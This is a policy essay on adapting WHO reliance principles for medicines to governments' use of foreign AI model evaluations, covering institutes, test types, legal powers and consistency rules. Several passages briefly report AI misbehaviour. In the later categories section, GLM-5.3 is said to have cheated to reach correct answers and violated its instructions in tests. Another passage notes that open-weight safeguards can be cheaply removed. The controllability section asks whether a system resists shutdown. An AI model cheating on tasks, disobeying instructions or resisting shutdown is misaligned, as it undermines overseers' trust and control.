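# Applying the WHO Good Reliance Practices to Foreign Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

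## What the WHO guidance says, and why a state might apply it to AI

In regulatory reliance, a public authority gives significant weight to another authority's assessment of a product but remains responsible for its own decision. Medicines regulators have worked this way for decades. Governments now have a similar need with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. A ministry may have to decide whether to let public hospitals use such a model when nobody in the country can test it. Testing requires specialists, computing power and access granted by the developer. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that some countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest systems, and that public institutes must compete with AI companies for staff.

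Suppose a public institute abroad has tested the model and published its findings. The report may be the best evidence the ministry will ever have, so ignoring it would be a waste. But adopting its conclusion outright would leave the decision to people who work for another government and who may have had other uses of the model in mind. The World Health Organization (WHO) has written guidance for medicines regulators who face this choice about drugs, and most of it covers the options between ignoring a foreign assessment and adopting it outright.

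### Origin, status and purpose

Reliance is older than the WHO guidance. WHO has run a certification scheme for medicines in international trade since 1969, and in 1995 the European Union introduced a procedure for member states to recognise each other's marketing authorisations. The written principles began in the Americas, where the Pan American Network for Drug Regulatory Harmonization, after discussions in 2016, asked the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office, for a concept paper. PAHO's paper, *Regulatory reliance principles*, was presented at the network's conference in San Salvador in October 2018. At the same conference, Harvey (2018) of the European Medicines Agency, in *Reliance and strengthening of regulatory systems*, described reliance as taking account of an assessment that others have done while keeping responsibility for your own decision. PAHO (2019)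 reported a recommendation to describe reliance as the use of other jurisdictions' regulatory decisions. WHO later adopted a wider definition that also covers assessments and other information.

The drafting took two years. According to the schedule in WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), officials presented the concept to WHO's expert committee on pharmaceutical specifications in the same week as the San Salvador conference. Regulators met in Geneva on 19 September 2019 and chose the Pan American concept note as the basis for WHO's text. WHO consulted the participants of that meeting in the spring of 2020 and the public twice between June and September. The committee adopted the text on 15 October 2020, according to slides by WHO (2020). WHO published it the next year as *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products*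 (2021), Annex 10 of WHO Technical Report Series No. 1033.

WHO describes the annex as high-level guidance, and it is not binding. It encourages regulators to practise reliance but leaves each national authority to decide whether and how to do so. WHO treats binding arrangements, such as treaties under which governments uphold each other's decisions, as one option among several. A government can therefore apply the guidance to AI without taking on any obligation.

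The guidance's stated purpose is to make regulation more efficient and so improve access to medicines that are safe, effective and of assured quality. According to WHO in 2020, about a third of the world's national medicines regulators had limited capacity to perform their core functions. A small agency can use a larger agency's completed assessment instead of repeating it, and assign its own staff to work that no foreign agency can do for it, such as tracking side effects among local patients and overseeing local factories.

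Only part of this purpose applies to AI. Both fields are short of experts, and the argument against repeating work is equally good in both. But the fields differ in how products reach users. A medicine normally stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so delay keeps patients waiting for treatment, and WHO counts shorter timelines among the benefits of reliance. A frontier model can reach a country's users over the internet on the day its developer releases it, without an application to any ministry. An official who looks abroad for an evaluation mostly wants evidence she would otherwise lack, and she may be in no hurry. She can give less weight to WHO's case for reliance where it rests on speed.

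Regulators of other health products have taken up the guidance. IMDRF (2026), the forum of medical device regulators, cites it in a playbook on reliance. But APACMed (2026), an association of medical technology companies, reported that regulators had met practical problems that the WHO guidance and its companion documents do not address well enough, including trust between agencies and access to assessment data. The association's members gain from faster approvals and have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties of reliance, so its complaint is somewhat credible. Both problems are likely to be worse in AI, where the institutes are only a few years old.

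### Reliance and recognition

Under WHO's definition, an authority practises reliance when it "takes into account and gives significant weight to" another body's assessment in reaching its own decision. An authority that reads a foreign report and sets it aside has therefore not practised reliance. In a 2020 draft, WHO had written only that an authority "may" give such weight, and that softer wording remains in ICMRA's *Statement from Global Medicines Regulators on the Value of Regulatory Reliance*, a declaration by an international coalition of medicines agencies. Under WHO's definition, the relying authority also remains independent and accountable for its decisions, however much it relies on foreign assessments.

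The WHO guidance lets a regulator rely on assessments by a foreign regulator or a "trusted institution", or on any other authoritative information. This breadth matters for AI because most of the bodies that test frontier models have no power to approve or ban them.

Recognition is a more formal kind of reliance, in which the authority accepts another regulator's decision without further assessment. WHO asks for evidence that the foreign requirements are sufficient to meet the domestic ones, and notes that recognition usually needs formal, binding legal provisions. Mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's decisions, takes longer because the parties must first assess each other's whole systems and show that they are equivalent.

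Two of WHO's examples show the difference between reliance and recognition. Singapore uses reliance when it gives a shortened evaluation to medical devices approved through certain routes in Australia, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, provided the intended use is identical to the one the foreign regulator approved. Mexico's regulator uses unilateral recognition, accepting marketing authorisations from a set of foreign authorities in place of its own assessment.

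### The six principles

WHO names six principles of good reliance: universality, sovereignty of decision-making, transparency, respect of national and regional legal bases, consistency, and competence. The coalition of medicines agencies lists the same six in its statement.

Under the principle of sovereignty, the national authority decides whether to rely on a foreign assessment and remains responsible if it does. Transparency requires the authority to disclose whom it relies on and why. The principle on legal bases requires reliance to fit domestic law, though where the law is silent, an authority may interpret existing rules as permitting it. Consistency requires the authority to define in advance the categories of product for which it will rely on others, and then to treat like cases alike. Competence requires the foreign body to be good at the assessment and the relying authority to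 keep staff who can apply foreign information domestically.

WHO lists the risk-based approach among five "key concepts" rather than as a seventh principle, alongside the distinction between reliance and recognition and the idea that reliance should continue through a product's whole life. Principles such as transparency and consistency apply to every act of reliance, while each authority draws up its own risk-based strategy, based on the products it sees, its expertise and its population's needs. WHO outlines four levels of reliance, from only checking that the product is the same to assessing it jointly with other regulators, but gives no scale for matching risks to levels.

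At every level, the authority must verify sameness, meaning that the product it is reviewing is essentially the one the foreign body assessed.

### The institutes that test AI models

To apply this guidance to AI, a government would first need a foreign body to rely on. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that evaluate advanced models, research evaluation methods, and exchange findings with foreign counterparts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, is among the largest. It says its mission is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, and it tests some models before their release. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it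 as the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models. CEPA, a think tank, mentions that the American work also includes a classified benchmarking process, so not all of it is open to foreign readers.

The tests come in three main kinds. Take a model that a tax authority wants to use as a coding assistant.

- A *capability evaluation* measures what the model can do when evaluators try to draw out its best performance. Here they might ask whether it can find and exploit a security flaw. The prompting, tools and tuning that they use to bring the ability out go by the name of elicitation.
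- A *propensity evaluation* measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, for instance to change files that nobody asked it to touch.
- A *safeguard test* measures whether the protections around the model prevent misuse, such as a dishonest employee's attempt to get help with stealing records.

A good result on one of these is not evidence of a good result on another. A model may be able to write an attack and almost never do so unprompted, yet have safeguards that fail as soon as someone rephrases the request. A report that covers only capability does not address the tax authority's other two concerns.

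Evaluators can also use a more direct measure, the human uplift test, to assess what a model adds to what a person could achieve without it. The test is rare in official documents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of laws and policies, found it only twice in its sample, in the EU's code of practice and in the UK institute's 2024 account of its approach.

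In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, evaluators from several governments agreed that a test may measure a model's best performance or its performance under expected real-world use, depending on the objective, which the evaluator should set beforehand. An official who mistakes one kind of test for the other will misread the result. The evaluators also agreed that safeguards may work differently in different languages and cultures. They had no settled practice yet for testing whole systems (a model together with the tools and software around it), which is what a tax authority would install.

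Those evaluators belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change of name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document for evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

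The Network is a forum whose members have promised each other little. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said that its work on testing "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". The members also planned to develop shared approaches to interpreting tests and to pass information and technical tools to countries at all levels of development. A government outside the Network could benefit from this work, but the statement does not commit members to accept each other's findings. Membership alone is also weak evidence that a body can test. In March 2025, the European AI Office had been a member for some months but had not yet carried out a technical evaluation of its own.

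### Universality, and institutes that divide the work

WHO's first principle is that reliance is for every regulator, whatever its maturity or resources. A shortage of either is only one reason to practise it. Some agencies have the right experts but too few of them, and others rely on a foreign agency to gain expertise they lack at home.

Practice in medicine supports the principle. A WHO survey found that reliance was widespread, especially among well-resourced regulators. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share assessment work in a consortium that dates from 2007. For medical devices, one audit of a manufacturer's quality system can satisfy the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The American and European medicines agencies belong to the coalition that issued the joint statement in favour of reliance.

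This evidence shows that rich regulators rely on each other, but it doesn't show whether their decisions are better as a result. WHO suggests that reliance can improve decisions, and even calls "regulating through reliance" the hallmark of a modern authority, but it also urges regulators to begin measuring the effects. The annex is partly advocacy, and an official from another field should read it with that in mind.

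Applied to AI, universality would mean that even an institute able to run its own tests should consider using someone else's. Several proposals for dividing work between institutes support this idea. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that one institute could study the inner workings of models while another focuses on biological risks, which could be more efficient than each spending a little on everything. *AI Safety Institutes* raises the possibility of dividing work by region or theme. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on the UK institute and the European AI Office, gives the most detail. It suggests that the UK institute, which had evaluated 16 models at the time, could lead on new evaluation methods and frontier capabilities, while the European office could lead on standard frameworks and on fitting evaluations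 into regulation. It also notes that the UK institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could help the European office apply the EU's AI Act.

Thurnherr and colleagues also say that the division of work fails when results are relevant only in the country that produced them, or when one party's political priorities have shaped them, because the other party is then at a significant disadvantage. They say each body may have to work alone on evaluations that need sensitive information or deep access to a model.

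A further objection is stronger for AI than for medicine, because AI evaluators lack the largely settled methods that drug regulators have. A second assessment of the same drug data will often repeat the first, but a second team that tests an AI model with different elicitation may find an ability that the first team missed. The brief allows for this by recommending that both bodies interpret the results where the methods are uncertain. Universality therefore holds for AI institutes in a weaker form. They can sensibly divide the topics on which methods have settled, but some repetition is worthwhile on the rest. A state with no institute depends on others for that repetition.

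Widespread reliance can also spread one authority's mistake to many others. WHO recommends that authorities base their reliance on the original assessment, although it accepts that they may sometimes use a decision that was itself based on reliance. For AI, this means an official should work from the report of the institute that ran the tests, and treat three governments that all cite this report as one piece of evidence.

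### Proposals to use each other's evaluations

The clearest proposal that governments accept each other's AI evaluations is "Mutually recognise evaluation results", an entry in Thurnherr and colleagues' table of ways the British and European bodies might collaborate. Their text does not develop the idea and concentrates instead on lighter measures: consistent ways of measuring and reporting, clear policies on who evaluates which systems, regular meetings to interpret results, and a memorandum of understanding as a first step.

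The word "recognise" fits badly here, because WHO uses it to mean accepting a regulatory decision, and the UK institute makes none. According to the brief, the institute neither supervises compliance with rules nor investigates infringements, while the European AI Office does both. Another government can weigh the findings in a British report but cannot adopt them as a regulatory decision. For most AI evaluations, governments can therefore use reliance but not recognition until more of these bodies make regulatory decisions.

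The appendix to the WHO annex describes a closer model for the proposal. Under the OECD's system for chemical safety data, any member country accepts data from another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, but each country still draws its own conclusions from the data. Governments could in principle treat AI test results the same way, but they would first need agreed test procedures, which the Network has only begun to write. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how such a standard might arise. The institutes would agree on the steps for evaluating a given topic, and each would then build them into its domestic rules.

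These proposals concern bodies that already test or soon will. None covers how a government without an institute should use a report it receives. That guidance is needed, as the 2026 survey of twenty middle-power jurisdictions counted thirty provisions that require a national authority to evaluate. Another twenty-three set up institutes, sandboxes, toolkits and similar measures without requiring any particular kind of evaluation. The survey also found that these states tend to borrow their approach to independent evaluation from neighbouring fields. Draft bills in Nigeria and Kenya, for example, would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, a model taken from financial and standards regulation. Borrowing from medicines regulation would follow the same pattern.

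As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying the WHO text to the evaluation of AI models. Commentators cite medicines regulation when they discuss whether developers should need approval before releasing a model, but that debate is about what a regulator requires of a company, not how one government should use another's tests. The questions in the right-hand column below are therefore inferences from the WHO text, not questions WHO has asked.

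| Element of the WHO text | Its place there | Question for an official with a foreign AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance or recognition | Key concept | Is there a foreign decision to accept, or only findings to weigh? |
| Universality | Principle | Would the state use this evaluation even if it could run its own tests? |
| Sovereignty of decision-making | Principle | Who at home makes the decision and answers for it? |
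| Transparency | Principle | Can the state disclose which evaluation it used, and why? |
| Respect of legal bases | Principle | Does domestic law allow the use of a foreign evaluation here, or at least not forbid it? |
| Consistency | Principle | For which kinds of model and use will the state rely, and will the next similar case get the same treatment? |
| Competence | Principle | Has the institute shown that it can run this kind of test, and can anyone at home judge the report? |
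| Risk-based approach | Key concept | How much checking should the state add, given the harm if the foreign finding is wrong? |
| Sameness | Condition at every level of reliance | Is the model on offer the one that the institute tested, with the same tools and safeguards? |
| Applicability | One of the four levels of reliance | Do the findings hold for local languages, laws, uses and systems? |
| Life cycle | Key concept | What happens to the decision when the developer updates the model? |

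## Defining the decision and keeping responsibility for it

Before studying a foreign evaluation closely, an official should write down the decision she wants to use it for. One sentence is enough if it names the body that will decide, the model, the intended use, the deadline, and what will happen if nobody decides. The last item is easy to overlook because people can keep using a frontier model while the ministry decides.

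"Is the model safe?" is too vague to define the decision, because the same finding can support different actions. Suppose an institute abroad reports that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common operating systems. The agency that protects government networks should speed up its patching. The agency that buys software may want the model more, since government programmers could use it to find flaws in their own systems. A ministry considering a ban would still need to know whether a ban would keep the model from attackers.

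### Five decisions and the evidence for each

A government with no frontier developer on its territory can still buy a model, allow it in critical infrastructure, restrict its sale, warn the public about it, or prepare defences against its misuse. The WHO guidance (2021) covers a similar range of tasks, from marketing authorisation to inspection and market surveillance, but is written on the assumption that medicines regulators handle them. AI decisions will often fall to different ministries, and each decision needs different evidence.

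A ministry that wants to buy a model for its staff needs capability, propensity and safeguard tests of the product it will install, run on the ministry's own tasks and in the languages its staff use. A foreign report on whether the model helps with biological weapons covers almost none of this. *Safety first?*, a 2024 commentary from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised the UK institute's approach on similar grounds and called for evaluation specific to the context of use. Japan has put such requirements into its purchasing. Its 2026 procurement guideline requires testing through check sheets, with verification before release and again after a major model update, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

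Before allowing a model in a power grid or a hospital network, a regulator needs to know how the whole installation fails and whether operators can stop it. Few rules require this information. The same survey found requirements to test controllability in only two places, India and the Australian state of New South Wales, which has its agencies ask whether staff can shut a system down without the system resisting. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that, where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, evaluators test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and operators remain able to take over from the system, roll it back or shut it down. A foreign institute can test the model, but it cannot tell the regulator whether staff at a local power station could take over from it.

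A restriction on sale needs the most evidence because it takes the product away from everyone, including people who would have used it well. Besides a finding of dangerous capability, the ministry needs to know that the danger persists with the developer's safeguards switched on, that the model offers attackers something they could not get from another model, and that the restriction would limit their access to it. If anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), a ban on sales may affect only law-abiding customers.

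A public warning requires much less evidence. The ministry needs good reason to think the fault is real, and it needs to know whom it affects and what they can do about it. A propensity evaluation in which a chatbot often gave wrong doses for common medicines would be enough, provided the institute tested the version people use. The ministry can state in the warning how uncertain the finding is and can withdraw the warning later, though repeated false alarms would damage its credibility.

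A capability finding may be enough for a state to prepare defences. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The American order, signed in June, directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches with AI firms and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. Another state could do something similar without any authority over the developer. It should do so even if nobody in the country can buy the model, because attackers elsewhere may have it or something like it. The useful test here draws out the model's best performance, since underestimating an attacker is usually the worse mistake.

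### What the foreign bodies decide, and what they leave open

A medicines regulator assesses a new drug and decides whether to authorise it, and other regulators can recognise that decision. In the European Union, as WHO notes, regional decisions bind the member states, while regional procedures in southern Africa, the Gulf and the Caribbean produce recommendations that each state considers when making its own decision. AI evaluations rarely end in a decision or a recommendation.

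The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) made clear from the beginning that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe and that the institute would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The paper also cautioned, on scientific grounds, that evaluations may fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities or to establish that safeguards work. The trade association techUK (2024) repeated the position a few months later, describing the evaluations as early warnings and leaving release decisions to developers.

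This is still true nearly three years later. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. However, according to the survey of middle powers, it has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot force a developer to change a model. So an official who writes that a model "passed" the British tests is claiming more than the institute does.

The American position is less clear. Under the June 2026 executive order, developers may voluntarily submit models to the federal government. If a model qualifies as a "covered frontier model" under a classified benchmark, the developer gives the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to other trusted partners. Tom's Hardware reports that the order authorises no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. But Mondaq's legal summary, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, judges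 that the administration intended voluntary participation to achieve much the same result. Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* goes further and calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The administration finalised the detailed framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close it comes to licensing or, as Conner points out, whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The designation is a decision, but it only classifies a model by its cyber capabilities, so a relying state should not treat it as a refusal, or treat the model's later release as American approval.

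Foreign decisions may also be based on grounds other than test results. In 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label. A state that copied such a decision without knowing the reasons could not tell whether it was acting on a safety finding or joining a dispute between a government and a supplier.

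The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to do adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, though the provider can contest the presumption. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand information, run its own evaluations, require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or order its withdrawal, and impose fines. The survey of middle powers stops at 30 July 2026, so it describes these enforcement powers but not how the Commission uses them.

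Even these powers do not produce the equivalent of a marketing authorisation. The Commission supervises models after release, and the Act does not require an independent party to take part in the provider's testing. Another government could recognise a European order to withdraw a model if its own law allowed that, but it could not treat the lack of an order as approval, since the AI Office may never have examined the model. The closest equivalent is a conformity assessment that the AI Office performs before certain systems built on general-purpose models reach the market. This assessment covers the system, not the underlying model.

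Recognition would be difficult even between jurisdictions with binding rules. South Korea also regulates the most capable models by law, but its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. A European order could therefore concern a model that falls outside the Korean class.

### Permission to rely and power to act

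WHO's principle on legal bases allows an authority to interpret existing rules as permitting reliance if nothing forbids it. A government can also introduce reliance through a policy change that is broadly consistent with its legislation. If the law forbids reliance, WHO suggests that the government consider revising it within a reasonable time. WHO adds that laws allowing reliance should be meant to increase efficiency and capacity, not to keep spending on regulation as low as possible.

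This permission is broad when applied to AI, because few countries are likely to have a law that mentions foreign AI evaluations. A procurement rule that requires buyers to consider technical quality probably allows them to use a foreign evaluation, but a rule that accepts certificates only from nationally accredited laboratories probably doesn't allow one to replace the certificate.

An AI ministry may be free to use any foreign evaluation but have no authority over the model it describes. The WHO text can largely assume such authority, since medicines laws already let regulators refuse a product.

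The survey of middle powers gives some idea of how common this is. Its five researchers read primary legal and policy texts from twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Union. None of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, so each has to govern models built elsewhere. The researchers looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded 382 provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, along with 205 cases where a completed search found nothing. Only 22 percent of the provisions are binding, and half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

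Binding duties to evaluate are even rarer. Of the survey's 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025. The survey's abstract mentions only the EU duty, but its detailed findings include the Korean one. Of all 136 provisions, 43 place the duty to evaluate on the organisation using the system and 40 place it on the provider. Ninety involve self-assessment, while thirty allow for an independent third party.

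These rules name sixteen kinds of test but mostly don't state a pass mark, which is the most important gap for a relying state. An official who receives a foreign finding will therefore seldom find in her own country's law what result should make her act, so she or her minister has to set that threshold.

The survey covers a deliberate selection of jurisdictions, so its percentages do not describe the world. It excludes defence and national security law, where some governments may have stronger powers. Language models extracted most of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text. The coding records what the documents say, not what officials do, which probably makes some states look weaker than they are. A Japanese interviewee said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's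 guidance on AI risks its licence. In Chile, industry resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on transparency, yet chatbots on commercial sites there now identify themselves as AI.

In Japan and the Emirates, the state already had power over the companies for reasons unrelated to AI. Existing powers like these are often the most practical ones for a state without an AI statute. A purchasing department can refuse to buy, an energy regulator can set conditions for the companies it licenses, and a consumer agency can usually publish a warning. Only a restriction on sale to the general public clearly needs a law that applies to the seller, and the survey suggests that few of these states have one aimed at the model itself. Similarly, using public information on 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for constraining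 permissions and controlling deployment.

### Whether a state that cannot check is still deciding

The sovereignty principle in the WHO text holds that reliance "does not imply dependence" and is not a way for an agency to outsource its decisions. But the principle does not give a ministry the means to judge a test. A sceptic could still say that sovereignty here is nominal, because if nobody in the ministry can tell whether the foreign institute tested the model well, the ministry will do whatever the report implies and contribute only a signature.

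A minister cannot check the work of the experts she depends on at home, but she can question them, ask others for a second opinion, and replace them if they keep getting things wrong. She has no such power over a foreign institute. If the institute has underestimated a dangerous capability, the relying state will probably not notice until something goes wrong. Staff who can judge a report reduce this weakness but do not remove it. The weakness matters more for a ban based on a finding about biological weapons, which depends almost entirely on the foreign measurement, than for a purchase, which also depends on needs and conditions that the ministry knows better than any institute abroad.

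The sceptic overlooks that a decision involves more than checking the measurement. Medicines regulators can depart from a foreign assessment without repeating any clinical trials. WHO mentions climate as one ground for doing so, since a tablet that keeps well in a temperate country may degrade in a hot and humid one. A regulator in the tropics can accept everything in the foreign report about the drug's effects and still require further stability data from the manufacturer, and it can announce that requirement before any application arrives. A ministry whose staff will use a model in Swahili could do the same if the institute tested the model only in English.

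This suggests a practical test. A state still makes its own decision if it can name in advance a reason for which it would depart from the foreign finding, and has the power to do so. The reason has to be specific enough for officials to recognise when it applies. "Serious concerns" would not qualify, because anyone could claim to have them or not. A state might depart in either direction, rejecting a model despite a favourable foreign report, or buying one that was found dangerous on the grounds that only its network defenders will use it.

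The examples below are inferences from WHO's principles, not conditions that any government is known to have adopted.

| Decision | A reason to depart from the foreign finding | Power the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the model for government | The institute did not test the tasks or languages for which staff will use it | Control over its own purchasing |
| Allow it in critical infrastructure | Local operators could not take over from the model in time to prevent damage | Authority to license or supervise the operator |
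| Restrict its sale | An equally dangerous model is already free to download | A law that reaches the seller |
| Warn the public | The fault affects a feature that the developer does not offer in the country | A mandate to publish advice |
| Prepare defences | The country's networks do not run the software in which the model found flaws | Authority over public networks, and cooperation from private operators |

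A state could pass this test on paper and never depart from a foreign evaluation. A record of real departures would be better evidence of independence, but a new arrangement won't have one yet. The test also doesn't protect against a mistaken measurement. The state takes the measurement on trust and should say so in its written decision.

If the state has a reason to depart from the foreign finding but no power to act on that reason, the official should return to the sentence she wrote at the start and change the decision. A ministry that cannot restrict a model may still be able to refuse to buy it or warn people about it, and both need less evidence. If the state cannot name any reason to depart, it is in practice treating the foreign finding as its own decision. That resembles recognition, but without the legal provisions and the comparison of requirements that WHO expects, and often based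 on a report in which the evaluators declined to say whether the model was safe.

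## Writing a rule that treats like cases alike

After a ministry has decided about one model, another supplier will offer a different one for the same job. Officials who start afresh each time will be tempted to rely on the foreign reports that support the choice they already prefer and find fault with the rest. The consistency principle in WHO's guidance counters this by tying reliance to "specific, well-defined categories of products and processes". The authority must also define which of its activities the reliance covers, so a ministry could not use a rule written for purchasing to justify a ban.

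WHO also advises the authority to publish its reliance strategy, which should have the backing of senior management and enough detail to guide staff in their daily work. A supplier that lost a contract could then check whether the ministry had held the winner to the same standard. Publication might also help a developer tune its model to the tests the ministry relies on. That risk is small if the ministry names only the kinds of evidence it wants, since the foreign institute chooses the test tasks.

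### How device regulators set up a reliance programme

IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) gives medical device regulators more detailed advice on drafting. In the preparatory stage, a regulator looks at what its neighbours do, checks its own law, compares possible reference authorities, works out whether it needs agreements with them, consults staff and industry, and weighs the costs. It then defines the scope of the programme, writes eligibility criteria and procedures, trains its staff, and sets up a system for monitoring results and managing changes. The order is flexible, except that the regulator should settle the scope before writing detailed procedures.

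Much of this carries over to AI. In one of IMDRF's examples, a regulator with four risk classes for devices compares them with a foreign regulator's three. The foreign regulator exempts low-risk devices from registration, so the first regulator relies on its decisions only for the moderate- and high-risk devices it has assessed. A ministry can likewise compare its own categories with an institute's tests and leave out whatever the institute does not test. IMDRF also recommends checking whether public information is sufficient before negotiating for confidential information. It adds that reliance can often work without the other authority's participation, which suits a small state with little to offer an AI institute in return.

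IMDRF also suggests a pilot. The single-audit scheme for device manufacturers ran as a pilot from 2014 to 2016 before its final approval. A ministry cannot spend three years on a pilot when models change every few months, but it could have two officials separately apply its draft rule to a few published evaluations. If they reach different answers, the categories are too vague.

The steps that depend on the manufacturer are hard to apply to AI developers. IMDRF expects a reliance programme to offer companies an incentive, such as faster review, and in its examples the manufacturer submits proof of the foreign approval. An AI developer that has not applied to the ministry for anything has no reason to submit documents. The ministry can easily demand them only in purchasing, as a condition of the contract.

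### Original and second-hand assessments

WHO prefers the original assessment, and IMDRF turns that preference into an eligibility question by asking whether the foreign regulator must have done a full review itself or could have based its decision on someone else's. For AI evaluations, answering this question takes some investigation.

GLM-5.3 is a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超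 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, repeated CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) released so far. An official with all three documents therefore has only two separate assessments of the model.

An original report can contain second-hand findings. For its report on the earlier GLM-5.2, CAISI used both its own tests and the developer's self-reported results. Developers' results can differ greatly from independent ones. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro model as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI's tests put it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The rule should therefore apply to each finding separately, based on who ran the test behind it.

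Press summaries are weaker still. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, but in the original that figure is an average over several models. The evaluators also updated their assessment three weeks after publishing it, so anyone relying on a July news story would have missed the update.

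A ministry may sometimes have only a second-hand account, such as an ally's summary of a classified evaluation. That could be enough for a public warning, but it is a poor basis for restricting a model's sale.

### Drawing the categories

Intended use is the natural place to start, because a ministry knows what it wants the model for before it reads any report. A category such as "drafting letters to taxpayers" can also outlast many versions of a model. But institutes do not organise their tests by intended use. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning, none of which is much like writing to taxpayers. Uses also change, and staff who have a model for letters may soon ask it whether a claim is valid.

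Categories based on capability domains would match the reports better. They would also allow for uneven performance across domains. V4 Pro, for example, nearly equalled the best American models in mathematics but trailed well behind them in cybersecurity. But nobody at the ministry makes decisions about cybersecurity as a whole. A high cybersecurity score can be a reason both to buy a model and to guard against it, so a single rule for the domain would have to support both responses.

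A system's autonomy, meaning what it may do without a person's approval, is more closely related to the harm it could cause. A coding assistant that suggests changes can waste a programmer's time, while one that makes them unasked can delete records. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model completed multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. The article advises testing whether a model follows instructions before giving it more access or autonomy. However, autonomy depends on the installation rather than the model, and an administrator can change it with one setting. The category therefore has to refer to something an auditor can see, such as whether the system can run commands without approval.

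Whether the weights are open is easier to establish, and it affects how useful a safeguard test is. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, cautions that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist hostile prompts well. The House committees estimate that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

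A model can move from closed to open quickly, though. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Buyers may also not know which model a product uses. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt and rename an open model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Because the committees found no competitive American alternative among open-weight models, a strict rule on open weights would mainly affect Chinese developers. Such a rule is defensible if it rests on the technical point about safeguards and applies equally to open models from other countries.

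None of the four criteria is enough alone. The rule should define each category by use, because the ministry makes decisions about uses, and subdivide it by autonomy where mistakes could do real damage. The capability domain and the status of the weights then determine which findings count.

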